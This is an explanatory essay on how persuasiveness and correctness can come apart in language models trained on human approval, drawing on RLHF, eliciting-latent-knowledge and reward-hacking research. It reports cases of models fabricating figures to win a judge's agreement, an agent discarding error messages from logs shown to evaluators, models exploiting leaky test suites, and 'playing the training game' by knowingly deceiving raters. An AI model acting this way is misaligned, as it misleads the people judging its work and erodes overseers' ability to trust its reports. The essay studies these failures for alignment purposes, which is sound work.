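# Three senses in which persuasiveness and correctness can be separable in a neural network

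## What persuasiveness, correctness and separability mean in a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and people mostly judge the text by reading it. An answer is correct if it is true and persuasive if it convinces its reader. The two often go together, since a true answer tends to be easier to defend, but an answer can have one property without the other. Researchers who study how models learn from human ratings want to know how much the two can diverge, and how. They use "separable" for several different claims about this, and evidence for one claim can be no evidence for another.

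*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a wrong answer that convinced its reader. The model had to choose whether redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which are free to read, (A) promises better publications or (B) brings publishers more money. It chose B, which is wrong, and supported it with quoted studies and figures of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion a year for the American one. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. It also has little to do with publishers' income. The reader, who had three minutes on a test whose source passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), agreed with the model and cited the statistics. Before its last round of training, the model had also chosen B, but with a vaguer argument and no figures.

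The **judge** is whoever reads an output and accepts, rejects or scores it. **Correctness** is whether the output's answer or claims are true, by a standard the judge does not control. Here the standard came from three to five people who answered the question without a time limit. **Persuasiveness** is how far the output moves the judge towards accepting it, whether or not it is true. **Approval** is the judge's acceptance or score when developers use it as the reward in training.

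Persuasiveness always depends on the judge. An argument that convinces someone who has three minutes may not convince the same person when they have an hour and can consult the passage. The judge can also be another model. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that rebuttals with more reasoning changed models' answers more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct.

### How training brings in a judge

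A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during use. The model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on examples of good outputs so that it produces similar ones. Wen and colleagues made their question-answering model by fine-tuning a model with seven billion weights on answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate.

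In reinforcement learning, the model writes an output, the output is scored, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come indirectly from people. Human rating is slow and expensive, so developers collect a batch of ratings and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the model's outputs.

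Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse: true correctness ($R^*$), the verdict of a person with limited time ($R^{\text{human}}$), and the score used in training ($R^{\text{train}}$). RLHF raises $R^{\text{train}}$. Whether $R^{\text{human}}$ also rises depends on how well the training score matches the person's verdict, and whether $R^*$ rises depends on how closely that verdict matches the truth.

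In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every test for its problem, 34 tests on average. In a pilot study, the human judges typically wrote two or three simple tests per program and relied on those, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing just the two easiest tests. A reward that imitates fallible judges well will agree with their verdicts more than correctness does, and this one did. Its correlation with the verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for correctness, and was almost as high as the 0.63 between one judge and another.

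Reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't need a judge who finds the output convincing. A computer compares a sum with an answer key, or runs a program against its full set of tests, and the result serves as the reward. The method works only for tasks that have such a check, and it is only as good as the check. An answer key, for example, covers the final answer but not the explanation around it.

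### What researchers can see and change inside the network

As the network processes text, each layer produces a new list of numbers, called activations. These change with every input, while the weights do not. A neuron is a single unit with its own activation. A feature is a property that the activations represent, such as the subject being plural or the user being mistaken. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a computation.

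A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene. In an ablation, they delete the activations of chosen neurons, or replace them with activations from another input, and observe how the network's behavior changes. In steering, they add a vector to the activations. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, used steering to study sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. They computed a steering vector by averaging a model's activations over sycophantic replies and subtracting the average over non-sycophantic ones. Adding multiples of this vector while the model was running raised the rate of sycophantic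 replies, and subtracting them lowered it.

### Three senses of "separable"

**Behavioral separability** means that a model's outputs can be convincing but wrong, or correct but unconvincing, while the model's knowledge stays the same. Evidence for it comes from the outputs and judges' responses to them.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people two-choice puzzles. In one, someone takes a rock out of a canoe floating in a swimming pool and puts it in the water, and participants had to say whether the pool's water level rises or falls. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. Only 19% of people in a preliminary test got this right. In the main experiments, participants discussed some of the puzzles with an advisor, usually a language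 model that was told to argue for an assigned side and allowed to lie. The model could answer the questions correctly when asked to. Its weights, and so whatever it knew, were the same whichever side it had to argue.

In the first experiment, these chats lasted 1.2 minutes on average. The last puzzle was one the participant had felt unsure about, and the model always argued against the participant's answer. It persuaded participants 82% of the time when its side was false and 76% when it was true, a difference well within what chance could produce. The result also illustrates the other half of the definition, since about a quarter of the people the model tried to persuade of the right answer kept the wrong one.

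Truth did help with some judges. When Jones and colleagues pooled comparable conversations from all four of their experiments, the models won 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. Nearly all of the gap came from people who had been confident beforehand. The researchers estimated the gap at about one percentage point for a person who started out 50% confident and about 17 points for a person at 90%. Persuasiveness therefore depended least on correctness when judges had little to check the answers against. Because the models were following instructions, the experiments show what they can do, not what they would do unprompted.

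Persuasiveness and correctness can also separate without any lying. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made decisions using an AI system's predictions, some of which came with explanations written by a language model. The explanations seemed to make people rely on the predictions more, but they did not make the decisions more accurate on average.

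**Training-signal separability** means that training on some available reward or data improves a model's persuasiveness without improving its correctness, or the reverse. To test this, researchers have to train a model and measure its persuasiveness and correctness before and after training.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a flaw in the question-answering half of the Wen experiment. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage that the question was about. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible but could hardly reward it for being right. The software also cut the passages given to the model in training so short that in 86–88% of cases they no longer contained enough information to settle the question.

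Chandna and colleagues gave both networks the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller repairs. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. Their result covers only correctness, because they did not repeat the tests with human judges. Much the same kind of training succeeded or failed depending on whether the networks had the full passages, so separability in this sense depends on the reward and the data at least as much as on the network.

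**Mechanistic separability** means that persuasiveness and correctness depend on different circuits or features, so researchers can change one without changing the other. Only interventions inside the network test this directly.

Grammar and physical reasoning separate in this way. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each neuron mattered to each of 46 tasks in six models, then ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for one task at a time. Ablating the neurons for a language task cut accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on everything else. Ablating those for a physical-reasoning task cut accuracy by 16.0% on other physical-reasoning tasks and by 4.1% on everything else. Models without their language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned properly, while models without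 their physical-reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

Han and colleagues show that a network can keep some abilities in largely separate places, but they leave open whether persuasiveness and correctness are among them. Although text that is well-formed but wrong resembles text that is persuasive but wrong, no judge read these outputs, and good grammar is at most a small part of what convinces people.

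Separability in one of these three senses does not guarantee separability in another. Jones and colleagues got convincing falsehoods by changing an instruction, but the same circuit could have built the arguments for both true and false claims. Even if persuasiveness and correctness depended on separate circuits, there might be no reward in ordinary use that strengthens one without the other.

### Double dissociation

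For the mechanistic sense, researchers borrow a standard of evidence from neuropsychology, the double dissociation. Two abilities, A and B, are doubly dissociated when one intervention changes A but not B and another changes B but not A. In neuropsychology, the interventions are patients' brain injuries. Hans-Lukas Teuber defined the term in 1955, and Tim Shallice examined in a 1988 book what double dissociations can and cannot show about the structure of the mind.

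Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes two famous patients. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, yet he could repeat six digits just after hearing them. KF, who had a severe head injury, had the opposite problem. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, but he learned new material for the long term normally. Under the leading theory of the time, information could enter long-term memory only through short-term memory, so when Elizabeth Warrington told her colleague Shallice about KF, his first reaction was that the case was theoretically impossible.

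HM's case alone would have proved much less. His single dissociation fits a theory in which long-term memory uses everything short-term memory uses plus an additional component, and he had lost only that component. Often a single dissociation can be explained even more simply by one task being harder than the other. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which can be explained without a separate system for rare words. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, compare this with walking and running. Many people can walk but not run, because running demands more of the same legs and lungs, but nobody can run but not walk. Running and throwing, however, dissociate in both directions, because someone with a broken leg can still throw and someone with a broken arm can still run.

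Suppose a single system does both tasks, and damage leaves it with capacity $r$. Let $f(r)$ and $g(r)$ be performance on the two tasks, and assume extra capacity never hurts, so neither function falls as $r$ rises. Then if patient A has more capacity left than patient B, A does at least as well as B on both tasks. So if A beats B on one task and B beats A on the other, a single system of this kind can't explain the results.

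Davies, following Shallice, points out that a weaker pattern does not show that two tasks depend on separate systems. Suppose a mildly damaged patient scores 95 on the first task and 70 on the second, while a severely damaged patient scores 20 and 40. One system at two levels of damage is enough to explain all four scores, because the mildly damaged patient outscores the other on both tasks. The scores look like a double dissociation only because each patient does better on a different task.

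If ablating part of a language model makes its answers less accurate but judges still accept them, the reason may simply be that correctness depends on more of the network than persuasiveness does. Damage almost anywhere would then produce this result. Evidence that the two are separable therefore also requires an intervention that makes answers less convincing without changing their accuracy. Studies of this kind do not always find the opposite effect. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) removed the units of a small network one at a time. The damage caused more errors on made-up words than on real ones, and no unit gave the opposite pattern.

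Even a proper double dissociation does not prove that there are separate parts. Blisters in one place on the hand stop a person throwing a javelin but not climbing a rope, and blisters in a slightly different place do the reverse, though both activities use the same hand and arm. Chater and Ganis follow this example with a simple memory circuit that can either repeat its input or hold on to one item. They damaged it in 30 ways. Five stopped only the repeating, nine stopped only the holding, and 16 stopped both. The circuit therefore showed a clean double dissociation, although it has no separate part for either job. Davies replies that a double dissociation was never meant as a deduction. It supports separate parts to the extent that they explain it better than the alternatives do, so researchers have to examine the alternatives.

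Separability can also differ from one network to the next. Baez and colleagues used the double-dissociation standard to test whether giving in to a user on a fact and giving in on an opinion are the same thing inside a model. They trained a probe on one kind of sycophancy and tested it on the other, with 0.5 being chance and 1 a perfect score. In Google's Gemma-3-12B the probes still scored 0.87 and 0.91, which suggests that the two kinds largely share features. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B the scores fell to 0.61 and 0.70. The split in Llama was still only partial, because steering with the vector for the other kind moved the rate of sycophancy by 11 and 19 percentage points, compared with 22 and 59 for the matching vector.

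The distinction between persuasiveness and correctness is urgent because training on approval could come to favor answers that only seem right. As models take on work that their judges cannot check, being right may keep getting harder while seeming right does not. Past some level of capability, a model could then get approval more easily with answers that only seem right than with correct ones.

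## What the worry about faked approval requires

A model "fakes approval," as the term is used here, when a judge accepts its wrong answer, whether the model misled the judge deliberately or by accident. The worry is that training on approval will make this more common. This worry comes mainly from two essays, from 2021 and 2022, which contain arguments about what training would reward but no experiments.

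### Copying the judge instead of reporting the truth

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that holds a diamond. A model called the predictor receives a camera's view of the vault and a proposed sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and it predicts what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a copy or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But the predictor can only get such a video right if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering, so the network contains information that people need and can't get from the video.

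An obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would do well in those situations. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's internal representation of the room into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video. Christiano and colleagues describe this as the difference between what the human should believe and what the human would believe. If a thief fools the camera well enough, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

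The human simulator scores higher than the direct translator if the training answers contain any mistakes, because it reproduces them. If the answers contain none, both reporters get the same score. More careful labelling can therefore remove the human simulator's advantage, but it can't make the direct translator score higher.

Data could expose a reporter that simulates human judgment if the truth and the human impression differ and the label follows the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider asking one person to operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary onlooker would fail on this data. One that simulates a very thorough human, who checks every trick a person could think of, would pass, but it would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

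Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. Their counterpart to the human simulator is the evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable. They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every "robustly capable" agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. In their example, an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and gets every label right. A model trained on the labels might learn to predict whether code is correct, or whether the engineer would call it correct. These predictions differ only when the code has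 faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorems prove less than the title suggests. A robustly capable agent is one that behaves optimally under every change of circumstances, and no real network does. The result for a faultless evaluator shows that a risk exists but doesn't measure its size, and it applies only to training that doesn't favor some agents over others that perform equally well. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. More encouragingly, one of their theorems shows that in suitable environments, an agent with enough information and capability will always guess correctly, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers then also rewards honesty, wherever somebody can check what is true.

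### Playing the training game

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) extends the argument from a reporter to a whole model. Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable model, Alex, on human ratings across a wide range of tasks. Alex would learn a lot about its raters, since so many of its tasks involve working with people. When the raters are wrong about something and Alex has the right answer, honesty earns a lower score. In her example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and if Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably score better by keeping quiet.

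Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game", which means making one's behavior look as good as possible to the raters and knowingly disregarding what they intended whenever that scores better. The company could hire more thoughtful raters, ask Alex to justify its choices, or set up situations where lying seems advantageous and then penalize it. She expects such measures to remove most everyday misbehavior, but she thinks they would change which deceptions are rewarded without eliminating them all. Honesty could at best score as well as playing the training game, and only if the training data contained no situation in which Alex could see that deception would score higher.

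Cotra isn't convinced by arguments that training would settle on honesty anyway because honest strategies are simpler or more natural. The worry about faked approval requires much less than her conclusion about AI takeover, which needs several further assumptions, such as companies racing ahead with only basic precautions.

### The unknowing case and the knowing case

Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. They don't formally define knowledge, but they describe a telltale sign of it, which is that the model correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place. This is the **knowing case**, in which the model represents the right answer but gives a convincing wrong one because the judge will accept it.

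In the **unknowing case**, training makes wrong outputs more convincing even though the model does not represent them as wrong. If raters like answers with figures, for example, a model trained on their ratings may start adding figures everywhere, including in support of its mistakes. The answer about open-access journals, with its invented figures in the billions, could belong to either case, and we can't tell which by reading it.

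The knowing case requires a network to still represent the right answer after it has learned to give a different one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* shows that this can happen. It describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt, and probes could usually still read the correct answer from their activations. Training on approval could also overwrite the right answer, and the case would then no longer be a knowing one.

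If the right answer is still in the network, a probe might recover it. Otherwise, somebody has to check the output against outside evidence.

### A simple model of approval

Whether training favors faking depends on how valuable the alternatives are. The following model compares them, but it simplifies by reducing a network's behavior on all kinds of questions to three numbers and assuming that training can change each one separately.

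Let $C$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $a_1$ the share of correct outputs the judge accepts, and $a_0$ the share of wrong outputs the judge accepts. Approval, the share of all outputs that the judge accepts, is then

$$A = C\,a_1 + (1-C)\,a_0.$$

Writing $\nabla$ for the rate of change as training adjusts the weights, the product rule gives

$$\nabla A = (a_1-a_0)\,\nabla C + C\,\nabla a_1 + (1-C)\,\nabla a_0.$$

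Approval can rise because more answers are right, because right answers become more convincing, or because wrong answers become more convincing. Only the last is faking, and the approval it adds is proportional to the share of answers that are wrong.

If training can't change the acceptance rates, only the first term remains, and the outcome depends on the gap $a_1-a_0$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this case for reinforcement learning with an automatic checker that makes errors at fixed rates. If the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, accuracy rises towards 100%. If it accepts both equally often, accuracy drifts, and if it accepts wrong answers more often, accuracy falls towards zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) attributes this to the training method, which scores each output relative to others in its group. This cancels the reward that even wrong answers receive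 and leaves a signal proportional to the gap.

Even a rather poor checker can therefore be good enough. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best average score on unit tests (small automatic tests of a program) was 0.892 when the checker wrongly accepted 5% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 5% of good ones. The score was 0.869 when both error rates were 30%, and 0.781 when they were 50%, which makes the verdict a coin toss. These figures come from very few runs, but they suggest that moderate error lowers the score only slightly.

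Those errors were random, though, so a model had nothing to learn from them. A human judge's mistakes tend to follow patterns, such as trusting statistics or running only the two or three simplest tests. A model can learn these patterns, which changes $a_0$.

Let $k_c$ be the training effort needed to raise $C$ by one percentage point, and $k_p$ the effort needed to raise $a_0$ by one point. A unit of effort spent on correctness gains $(a_1-a_0)/k_c$ points of approval, and a unit spent on faking gains $(1-C)/k_p$. As long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, faking pays better when

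$$\frac{k_p}{k_c} < \frac{1-C}{a_1-a_0}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. The numbers below are invented to show how it behaves.

| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs, $C$ | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Correct outputs accepted, $a_1$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, $a_0$ | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Approval, $A$ | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Approval gained per point of $C$ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
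| Approval gained per point of $a_0$ | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Break-even ratio | 0.8 | 3.5 |

On the easier questions, faking is the more efficient way to raise approval only if a point of it takes less than 0.8 times as much effort as a point of correctness. On the harder questions, it is more efficient even at three times the effort. Approval is also slightly higher on the harder questions, so someone who looked only at the approval score would think the model was doing well. But the model is right only half as often on those questions, and 64% of the answers the judge accepts there are wrong.

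Early progress in either direction tends to reinforce itself. Suppose correctness and faking take equal effort to improve. On the easier questions, improving correctness raises approval more, and by the time $C$ has risen to 0.8 the break-even ratio has dropped to 0.4. But if something first pushes $a_0$ from 0.4 to 0.6, the ratio rises to 1.33 and faking raises approval more from then on, unless the effort required changes.

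The middle term matters too. A more confident tone or better formatting probably makes both right and wrong answers more convincing. Raising both acceptance rates by one point raises approval by $C + (1-C) = 1$ point, however many answers are right. In the examples, a one-point gain in correctness raises approval by only 0.5 points on the easier questions and 0.2 on the harder ones. General polish therefore raises approval more for the same effort, unless a point of polish takes more than twice as much effort as a point of correctness on the easier questions, or five times as much on the harder ones. This seems the most natural way for the unknowing case to arise, since the model doesn't need to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

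*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) has an example in which both acceptance rates change. An agent runs commands on a user's computer, and the human evaluator sees only a log file. The agent can discard error messages before they reach the log. Hiding errors earns the best ratings only if the evaluator's suspicion of a clean log is below a certain level. If the evaluator is too suspicious of good work, the agent earns the best ratings by choosing a worse course of action that makes its successes more convincing by filling the log with reassuring detail.

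### Where averages mislead

The model uses averages, but faking can be worthwhile on particular questions even when it isn't on average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models against real test suites that let some faulty programs through. The faulty programs did not become dominant, as the theory for fixed error rates predicts. But close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

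A model that can recognize such tasks has an advantage that the three numbers don't show. Suppose a judge accepts right answers 95% of the time on nine questions out of ten. On the tenth, the judge firmly believes a false answer, and accepts it 90% of the time and the right answer only 10% of the time. A model that is always right gets 86.5% approval. If it instead gives the false answer on the tenth question, its approval rises to 94.5% and its correctness falls to 90%.

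This is a numerical version of Cotra's example of the medieval Church. $k_c$ and $k_p$ hardly matter here, because they measure what it takes to learn something and this model has already learned the right answer. It only has to identify which questions the judge gets wrong. So a judge who is reliable overall can still reward knowing deception, and even a wide average gap between $a_1$ and $a_0$ doesn't rule it out.

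### Capability cuts both ways

A more capable model is right more often, so it has less to gain by faking. On the harder questions, if $C$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the acceptance rates stay the same, the break-even ratio drops from 3.5 to 2. At $C=0.9$ it is 0.5. A model for which faking is three times as hard as being correct would fake at $C=0.3$ but have reason to stop by $C=0.6$.

But a more capable model may also write and predict people better, so it can probably raise $a_0$ with less effort. If the relative effort of faking halves from 3 to 1.5 while $C$ doubles to 0.6, faking is still worthwhile. Developers also tend to give better models harder work, which lowers $C$ again, and judges find that work more difficult to check.

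Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a reason to expect manipulating the evaluation to become more rewarding than improving quality at some point. They model an agent that divides a limited budget of effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluator measures. An agent with a small budget does best to spend all of it on quality. As the budget grows, further effort on quality yields less, and past some threshold the agent gains more by making its outputs harder to evaluate. Wang and Huang call this a conjecture and say that their proof is incomplete. It also depends on the assumption that returns to quality diminish faster than returns to manipulation, which nobody can establish from first principles.

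The comparison of costs long predates language models. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) traces it to the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who asked in 1991 why it might be wise to pay teachers a fixed salary. Bonuses for test scores would draw effort away from things that tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. Later work on people who face automated decisions, such as credit scores, reaches a similar result. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), the relative cost and effectiveness of manipulation and improvement determine the overall pattern of who manipulates and who improves. Moving the pass mark changes where people switch between the two, but not the overall pattern.

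### Three imagined networks

None of the arguments so far has involved circuits. Three imagined networks help show which of the three senses of "separable" the worry depends on.

**The checked network** has two separate modules, one that works out answers and one that makes them convincing. Researchers could remove either without harming the other. Its training reward comes from a complete check of every output against the truth. It is separable in the mechanistic sense, and probably in the behavioral sense too, since it would argue well for a falsehood if instructed to. But wrong outputs earn no reward, however convincing they are, so training doesn't encourage faking. If the developers replaced the check with a hurried reader, the same network could start to learn faking with no change to its structure. So neither separate mechanisms nor the ability to produce convincing falsehoods is enough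 to justify the worry.

**The switching network** uses one mechanism for reasoning and argument in everything it writes. It also has a small switch that selects an answer based on the judge's weaknesses. The switch selects the right answer when the judge would probably catch a mistake, and a particular wrong answer when the judge would prefer it. The shared mechanism then generates the argument for the selected answer. When trained on approval, this network behaves as Cotra fears.

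A search for separate circuits for persuasiveness and correctness would nevertheless find none. Damaging the shared mechanism makes answers both less accurate and less convincing. Removing the switch makes the network give the right answer every time, which raises correctness and lowers the judge's acceptance on the questions where the judge is mistaken. Both interventions change both properties, so there is no double dissociation. The switch is a separate part, but it only chooses which answer to defend. The network defends that answer with the same machinery it uses when it is right.

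Such a switch might need very little new machinery. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues point out that a network that predicts the world must already have a good model of human behavior, which a human simulator could reuse. They think this reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter are trained together.

**The bound network** can become more convincing only by becoming more correct, perhaps because its judge is so thorough that nothing else works. Some of its wrong answers may still win approval, but training can't increase the rate at which they do, so $k_p$ is effectively infinite. The network might also write correct answers that nobody finds convincing, which would be a problem, but not faked approval. The worry doesn't apply to this network even if it keeps its knowledge and its eloquence in separate circuits, because the worry requires wrong outputs that can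 become more convincing.

The examples show that the worry requires only half of the behavioral sense and half of the training-signal sense. A model must be able to produce outputs that are convincing and wrong, and the reward that developers actually use must favor those outputs over correct ones that the model gives or could learn to give. It isn't enough that such a reward exists, or that training makes right answers more convincing. The knowing case also requires the model to retain its knowledge and to be able to predict where the judge goes wrong.

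Neither case needs separate circuits. The theorems of Friedl and colleagues also suggest this, since they describe an agent only by how it responds to different circumstances and assume nothing about its internal layout. Finding that persuasiveness and correctness share circuits would therefore offer little reassurance, and separate circuits would not by themselves be cause for alarm.

### Convincing a good judge may require being right

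The bound network may be more plausible than it sounds. On a hard question with a competent judge, being right could be the easiest way to be convincing, because a network that gives a false proof also has to hide the gap in it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, show how this can work even when cheating raises each grade faster than studying does. A teacher grades students on a test and on homework. A student can study, which helps with both, or cheat on the test, or copy the homework. If an hour of studying is worth 2 units on each piece of work and an hour of cheating is worth 3 units on only one, cheating is the faster way to raise either grade alone. But replacing one hour of studying takes $2/3$ of an hour of cheating on the test and $2/3$ of an hour of copying homework, or 80 minutes in all. With suitable weights on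 the two grades, the student does best to spend the whole time studying.

If cheating were worth 5 units per hour, the student could replace an hour of study with 48 minutes of cheating, and no choice of weights would get the student to study. By the same arithmetic, with four separate checks, honest work can be the better choice as long as cheating is no more than four times as efficient on each. A judge who runs a program, reads it, asks for an explanation and tries an unusual input might create this situation for a model, because a correct program passes all four checks.

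The argument is stronger when improvements last. In a single round, people have no reason to improve if improving takes more effort than gaming. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) considers repeated rounds, in which part of an improvement carries over to the next. This reduces the effective effort of improving, so a rule can encourage improvement where it would fail to in a single round. Something similar could be true of a model, because the ability to reason correctly should help on the next task and with the next judge, while a trick that works on one judge may not.

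Much depends on whether learning to fake one kind of answer helps with faking others. The student needs a separate trick for each grade, but a model that has learned what its judge finds plausible may be able to use that for the code, the explanation and the answers to follow-up questions. Extra checks by the same judge then add little. Checks that don't rely on the judge's impressions, such as running the program, are harder to fool in this way. The objection is therefore strongest when the judge has several independent ways to test an answer and some knowledge to test it against. The puzzle experiments of Jones and colleagues fit this, since truth helped most with people who were already confident. The objection is weakest in the cases that prompted the worry, where the model has information that the judge can't check at all.

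Honest reporting might also take less computation. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to compute what a person would infer from the whole scene, while a direct translator might just look up the answer in what the predictor has already computed. Developers could therefore encourage direct translation by penalizing long computations. They could also compare answers across many situations. If a reporter mentions tampering whenever it is obvious but never in nearly identical situations where it is hidden, something is wrong. To avoid detection, a simulator would have to give consistent answers across all of these situations.

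Christiano and colleagues take these ideas seriously but describe how a model might get round each one. Imitating a human stays roughly as hard as models grow, whereas translating from a huge and alien model of the world might keep getting harder. They leave open whether some consistency check would give honesty a lasting advantage. In terms of the approval model, these proposals all try to raise $k_p$ relative to $k_c$. Later experiments on training for persuasion and approval bear directly on how far they would succeed.

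### Why separate circuits could still matter

The worry doesn't require separate circuits, but they could affect how likely faking is. If a network builds its arguments in one place and works out its answers in another, training might strengthen the arguments without affecting the answers. That would lower $k_p$. It would also help the model keep its knowledge, making the knowing case more likely than the unknowing one. If the same circuits do both jobs, an update that makes wrong answers more convincing may damage the model's reasoning, or happen to improve it. Wang and Huang make the related point that when effort on a measured aspect of quality also improves an unmeasured one, the distortion shrinks, though it doesn't disappear unless the two are perfectly correlated.

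Separate circuits could also make faking easier to deal with. Researchers could monitor a circuit that becomes active only when the model is tailoring an answer to the judge, or ablate it and see whether the answers change. In the switching network, they would need to find the switch, which may be tiny, and a search for "the persuasion circuit" would miss it. If no such part existed because the model used its representation of the judge in everything it did, removing its ability to fake could also remove much of its ability to explain things to people.

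## Measuring persuasiveness apart from correctness

An average approval score can't show whether a model has become more correct or only more persuasive. For example, if a model is right half the time and a judge accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the approval rate is 55%. Further training could raise that rate to 70% by making the model right 80% of the time, with the judge's two acceptance rates unchanged. The rate could also reach 70% with the model still right only half the time, if the judge now accepts 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones.

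To tell these cases apart, researchers need outputs whose correctness somebody has established independently, and a count of how many of each kind the judge accepted. For the original judge and 200 outputs, the count is:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 70 |

The rows give the two acceptance rates, $a_1 = 0.80$ and $a_0 = 0.30$. The judge's overall accuracy can't replace these rates. It is 75% here, but a much more credulous judge who accepts 95% of correct outputs and 45% of wrong ones also has an accuracy of 75%.

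### Separating discernment from readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, turns the two rates into two more useful numbers. It assumes that each output leaves the judge with an impression of how right it looks, and that the judge accepts when the impression is strong enough. Correct outputs look better on average, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out,

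$$d' = z(a_1) - z(a_0), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(a_1) + z(a_0)].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a distance in standard deviations, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. The sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the judge tells correct from incorrect. The criterion, $c$, is the judge's threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A negative $c$ means the judge leans toward accepting.

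For the judge above, $z(0.80)=0.84$ and $z(0.30)=-0.52$, so $d'$ is about 1.37. Here are two ways the acceptance rates might change:

| | $a_1$ | $a_0$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Approval if half are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 0.55 |
| Everything looks better | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.28 | −0.64 | 0.70 |
| Wrong answers look better | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.74 | −0.47 | 0.67 |

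In the middle row, the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones almost as well as before, but accepts more of both. This is the general polish of the approval model. In the bottom row, the judge accepts correct answers no more often than before and $d'$ has nearly halved, so wrong answers in particular have become harder to spot. The criterion falls in both rows, so it can't distinguish the two cases without $d'$. Polish can do harm even when $d'$ is steady, since the judge in the middle row accepts two thirds more wrong answers than before.

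Explanations seem mostly to make model judges more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it is correct. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models to accept or reject proposed answers to questions about charts, medical scans and other images, varying the explanations while keeping the answers fixed. Adding an ordinary justification raised the acceptance rate from 77% to 87% for correct answers ($a_1$) and from 58% to 70% for wrong ones ($a_0$). The criterion fell by 0.39 on average, and the change in $d'$ was indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect.

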